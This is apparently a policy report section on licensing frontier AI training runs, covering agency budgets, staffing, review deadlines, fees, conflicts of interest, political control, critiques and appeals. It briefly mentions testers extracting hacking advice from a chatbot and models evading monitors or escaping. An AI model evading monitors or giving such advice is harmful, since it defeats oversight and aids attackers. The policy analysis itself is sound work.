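The US testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a government loan, and says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The British institute reports more than 100 technical staff.

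The NRC is much larger, although it also has to oversee dozens of operating reactors.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Can it refuse permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10–15 million | Probably a few dozen | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million | More than 100 technical staff | No |
| NRC, fiscal 2024 | More than $900 million | More than 2,500 | Yes |

Both governments plan to spend more on testing. In October, Britain announced an additional £120 million for its institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). NIST, the US centre's parent agency, would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (NIST, *Budget Updates and Discussion*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 9363, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million (FedScoop,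 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

A licensing body might need far fewer staff than the NRC. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Suppose ten developers each start two pretraining runs a year, and a team of 15 spends 90 days on each application. The body would then need about 75 people to handle the roughly five applications under review at any time. If each developer also applied six times a year for separate reinforcement learning runs, the body would need almost 300.

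### Recruiting people who could earn more elsewhere

Employees of the British institute, other than senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some call their time there a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wants the American centre to recruit people in the same way.

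Short stays bring in recent knowledge, but a body staffed entirely by visitors would keep losing the people who knew the reasons for its earlier decisions, so it would also need permanent staff. Legislators could exempt some of them from normal government pay scales. Paying 75 reviewers $1 million each would cost $75 million a year, which is a lot for a public agency but only 9% of the cost of the 87-day run in the earlier example.

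Developers could also lend employees to the body (secondment). These employees could explain how training systems work. But because they expect to return to their company, they should not write findings about it or its competitors.

Outside evaluators working inside a developer can learn things that government testers currently cannot. Companies do not tell the British institute's researchers how they train their leading models. Apollo will see checkpoints and training data at OpenAI, but only because OpenAI agreed. A law could give a licensing body's own reviewers that access and require the developer to keep providing it after an unfavourable report.

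Even from outside, the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers recently took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

However, finding a flaw is easier than showing that a run is safe. In November 2026 the institute told the prime minister there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Hiring more reviewers would not supply that evidence. A critic could conclude that licensing decisions would be guesses, but a supporter could reply that developers are already guessing, and that a licence at least lets someone else stop the run when a guess proves wrong.

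### Keeping up with releases

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about two months after it announced its Mythos model in April 2026, which is less time than many established reviews take.

| Review | Time | Two-month release intervals |
|---|---|---|
| New US reactor | Up to 18 months | 9 |
| New US drug | 6–10 months | 3–5 |
| European committee's opinion on a drug | Up to 210 days | About 3.5 |
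| US pathogen experiment | 90 days | 1.5 |
| US chip export | Up to 90 days | 1.5 |

The comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because developers can release several models based on the same pretraining run, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The body could also inspect the site and the monitoring system months before the run, leaving only the final forecasts and test plan for the last 30 days. But officials who have helped a developer improve its application may be reluctant to recommend refusing it, so a different team should write the findings.

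For reinforcement learning, the body could license a series of runs together. The licence would name the base model, the tools the developer may use and a limit on total compute, and the developer would need further permission to go beyond them. In the staffing example, reviewing each series instead of each run would cut applications from 80 a year to 40, and reviewers from almost 300 to about 150. But a developer may not know in advance which methods it will want to try, so the body would still have to review some changes at short notice.

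Developers sometimes choose to delay their work, even though delay is costly. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A company may accept a delay it controls more readily than one an official imposes, especially if its competitors carry on.

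### Fees, deadlines and safety

Applicants could pay for faster reviews, as drug companies have done in the United States since 1992. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA had used the fees to hire more reviewers. A higher share of drugs were withdrawn from the market for safety reasons after the fees began than before, but the size of the difference depended on which years the office compared.

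The deadlines that came with the fees may have caused more trouble than the fees. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. The finding is compatible with Carpenter and Ting's weak evidence that shorter reviews led to fewer wrongful approvals. Extra reviewers may speed up a review without making it worse, while an approaching deadline may lead reviewers to leave questions unanswered. A body licensing training runs should be able to extend a deadline once if it publishes the question it still needs to answer.

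The fees need not be high. A body with 300 staff, costing $400,000 each including overheads and computing, would spend $120 million a year. If that were split equally among 20 pretraining runs a year, the fee would be $6 million per run, or 0.7% of the cost of the 87-day run.

An agency funded by fees may still treat applicants as customers, because it wants more applications or worries that a company it refuses will lobby to cut its funding. A legislature could reduce this risk by charging the same fee whether the agency approves or refuses a run, and by guaranteeing the agency's budget for several years. If the law requires a refund when the agency misses a deadline, the money should not come from reviewers' salaries, because that would give them a reason to approve a run they had not finished examining.

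### When most experts have worked for developers

Ian Hogarth, who co-founded and chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company's estimated value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to as much as $900 billion in May 2026. On those figures, $10,000 of shares could have become $2.25 million, before allowing for new shares issued to other investors. Disclosure alone is weak protection when so much money depends on an official's decisions, so reviewers and decision-makers should have to sell their shares in AI developers before they start work.

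Past employment needs a less strict rule. Suppose a body has 12 experts, four from each of three leading developers. Excluding everyone who had worked for any developer would leave nobody, but excluding experts only from their former employer's applications would leave eight for each application. Those eight would have worked for the applicant's competitors and might be biased against it, so the team should also include academics or career officials.

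Reviewers may also hope for a job with the applicant. The law could bar them from working for a developer for a year after they review its run, and provide for their pay to continue if the ban leaves them without suitable work. A lifetime ban would probably discourage the people the body needs most from joining.

Officials can also use conflict-of-interest rules for political ends. In April 2026 the Trump administration, then in a dispute with Anthropic, pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Publishing the rules and applying them before an appointment would make it harder to use a conflict as a pretext for removing someone.

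### Political control and secrecy

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the centre has had no permanent director since. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the new executive order. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported instruction later that month. The centre had still not resumed publication in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

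CAISI appears to have tested Fable days before the government's controls took it offline, but Transformer reports that its results had little influence on the decision. A group of presidential advisers and business leaders had more influence. A licensing body could have excellent reviewers and still be ineffective if nobody had to consider their findings.

Supporters of the new arrangement think closer contact with the White House could bring the centre more attention and money. There is some evidence for this in Britain, where the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, and the institute appears to have more influence in government than CAISI does. The institute has continued to publish research, so contact with politicians seems less damaging than their power to dismiss the director or suppress a report.

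H.R. 9363 would establish the US centre in law, so a president could not simply abolish it. A licensing law could go further by giving the body's leaders fixed terms and requiring them to publish their decisions. Protecting leaders from dismissal may be hard in the United States, where the administration has challenged such protection in court. Congress is also considering whether the centre belongs in the Commerce Department, since that department's job is to promote economic growth.

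Security agencies can protect secrets well, but analysts expect them to share less with the public and outside researchers than a civilian agency would. The British institute also keeps much of its work private. A licensing law should therefore require the body to publish certain information in every case, such as the decision, the main dangers and the conditions. The law could also restrict reviewers to reading training code on secure machines at the developer's site, and make it a crime to pass the code on. This would not stop a reviewer from remembering a useful idea and taking it to a competitor, which is another reason to require a waiting period before reviewers change jobs.

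### The case against licensing

Some critics object to licensing even with a well-run agency. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that falling training costs would make licensing harder to enforce. They also thought licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect a large part of society. They preferred to strengthen the systems that attackers would target instead. Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), found technical and institutional obstacles to licensing, but also to disclosure, registration and auditing.

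Others worry more about growth or about who would control the agency. The AI Now Institute's collection of views on an "FDA for AI" quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who warned in 2023 of "technological stagnation". AI Now itself thinks requiring approval before release could force companies to test their products properly. But it thinks the process might also become a box-ticking exercise controlled by industry, and distract officials from enforcing existing laws. The Cato Institute fears that a president would use the agency to punish disfavoured companies, a particular danger for a technology that produces speech.

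The suspicion that licensing helps large companies is understandable. Sam Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale, and OpenAI was one of the few companies that could easily have afforded to comply. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would add 2.4% to the cost of an $833 million run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million run. Fees that rise with compute would not solve this, because the $20 million goes to the applicant's own staff and lawyers. A high licensing threshold and a shorter application for smaller runs would help more.

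#### What has changed since 2023

Events in 2026 strengthened both sides' arguments. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a publicly available model that outperformed the best American models on some tasks, although Moonshot said it still trailed Fable 5 overall. An American licence could not have stopped that training run, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement. Stronger defences are therefore worthwhile whether or not a government licenses its own developers.

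The attack on Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so a rule that begins at release comes too late for some dangers. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the American advocacy group ARI, calls the government's actions in June a de facto licensing scheme, so the practical choice may now be between a licence with published rules and one without them. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member who criticises the administration's methods, agrees that the danger of an AI catastrophe requires a response.

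Anderljung and colleagues, also quoted by AI Now, answer the claim that licensing is an extraordinary burden by pointing out that governments require permission in air travel, power generation, medicine and banking. The comparison justifies considering a licence, but it does not show that AI reviewers can measure danger as well as regulators in those fields.

### Liability, disclosure and audit

Liability gives a developer a reason to take care by making it pay for the harm it causes. Developers don't have to wait for permission, and liability applies even to dangers no official has listed. But it can be hard to decide who should pay. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* describes a start-up that turns another company's model into a sales agent and sells the agent to a third business. If the agent defrauds a customer, a court might have to divide the blame among all three companies.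 Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damages would exceed the developer's assets.

Disclosure would help governments learn before they regulate. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting rules, secure channels for information and whistleblower protection to build expertise without creating large barriers for developers. ARI would require confidential quarterly reports on how far developers have automated AI research, and a report within four business days of any important change. The faster report matters most for a run that lasts only 87 days. But none of these measures would let officials stop a run unless another law gave them that power.

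The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, would license auditors instead of training runs. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but the government would not have to approve each run. The bill would also create a supply of trained evaluators that a licensing body could later use. Its weakness is that developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so they could continue even if the auditor found a serious danger.

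These methods work well alongside a licence and are probably enough for most AI systems. The argument for adding a licence depends on whether a few training runs could cause harm so large or irreversible that compensation or reporting afterwards would be of little use.

### Challenging a decision

When the body refuses a licence, it should state in writing which claim in the safety case it rejected. Members who disagreed should publish their reasons too, with secret details removed. The developer can use a dissent as a starting point for an appeal, and later reviewers can use it to spot a weakness the majority may have missed. Publishing a dissent could also expose the dissenter to retaliation, so the body might withhold the name.

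An internal appeal should come next, because people with technical expertise can correct technical mistakes most easily. Officials who had no part in the original decision could have 14 days to check the calculations and consider new evidence.

When American judges review an agency's decision, they normally ask whether the agency followed the law and gave a reasonable explanation supported by its records. If it didn't, they usually send the case back instead of making the technical decision themselves. Courts reviewing licensing decisions could therefore correct bias, missing reasons or a misuse of power, but would rarely settle a dispute over whether a model can evade its monitors.

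The US Constitution might require stronger protection if courts decide that developing a language model counts as speech, which is an open question. A licensing law would then need clear standards, quick decisions and access to judges, and the government would have to justify each refusal. That last requirement would conflict with proposals that make the developer prove its run is safe.

#### May the run continue during an appeal?

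A developer appealing a refused application should not start training until it wins the appeal. If the licensing body has suspended a run, the developer can save a checkpoint and resume from it later, so a wrongful suspension delays the work but does not destroy it. The developer should keep the checkpoint secure during the appeal and not use it for other projects.

Whether a pause is worth its cost depends on how large and how likely the damage it could prevent is. In the earlier example, thirty idle days would cost about $288 million. To justify that cost, the chance of the damage would have to be above about 29% if the damage were $1 billion, but only about 0.3% if it were $100 billion. The developer could reduce its loss by using the chips for permitted work in the meantime.

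A judge should be able to make an exception, but only after hearing from the body's reviewers. American courts already consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm, and how waiting would affect other people and the public. A judge might let the run continue to its next hold point during a routine dispute over paperwork, but the run should stay paused after a suspected escape or theft.

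When a competitor or campaign group challenges a licence the body has granted, the run should instead continue under its licence conditions unless the challenger persuades a judge to stop it. If filing a case stopped the run automatically, a competitor could impose a delay costing $9.6 million a day just by paying a court fee.
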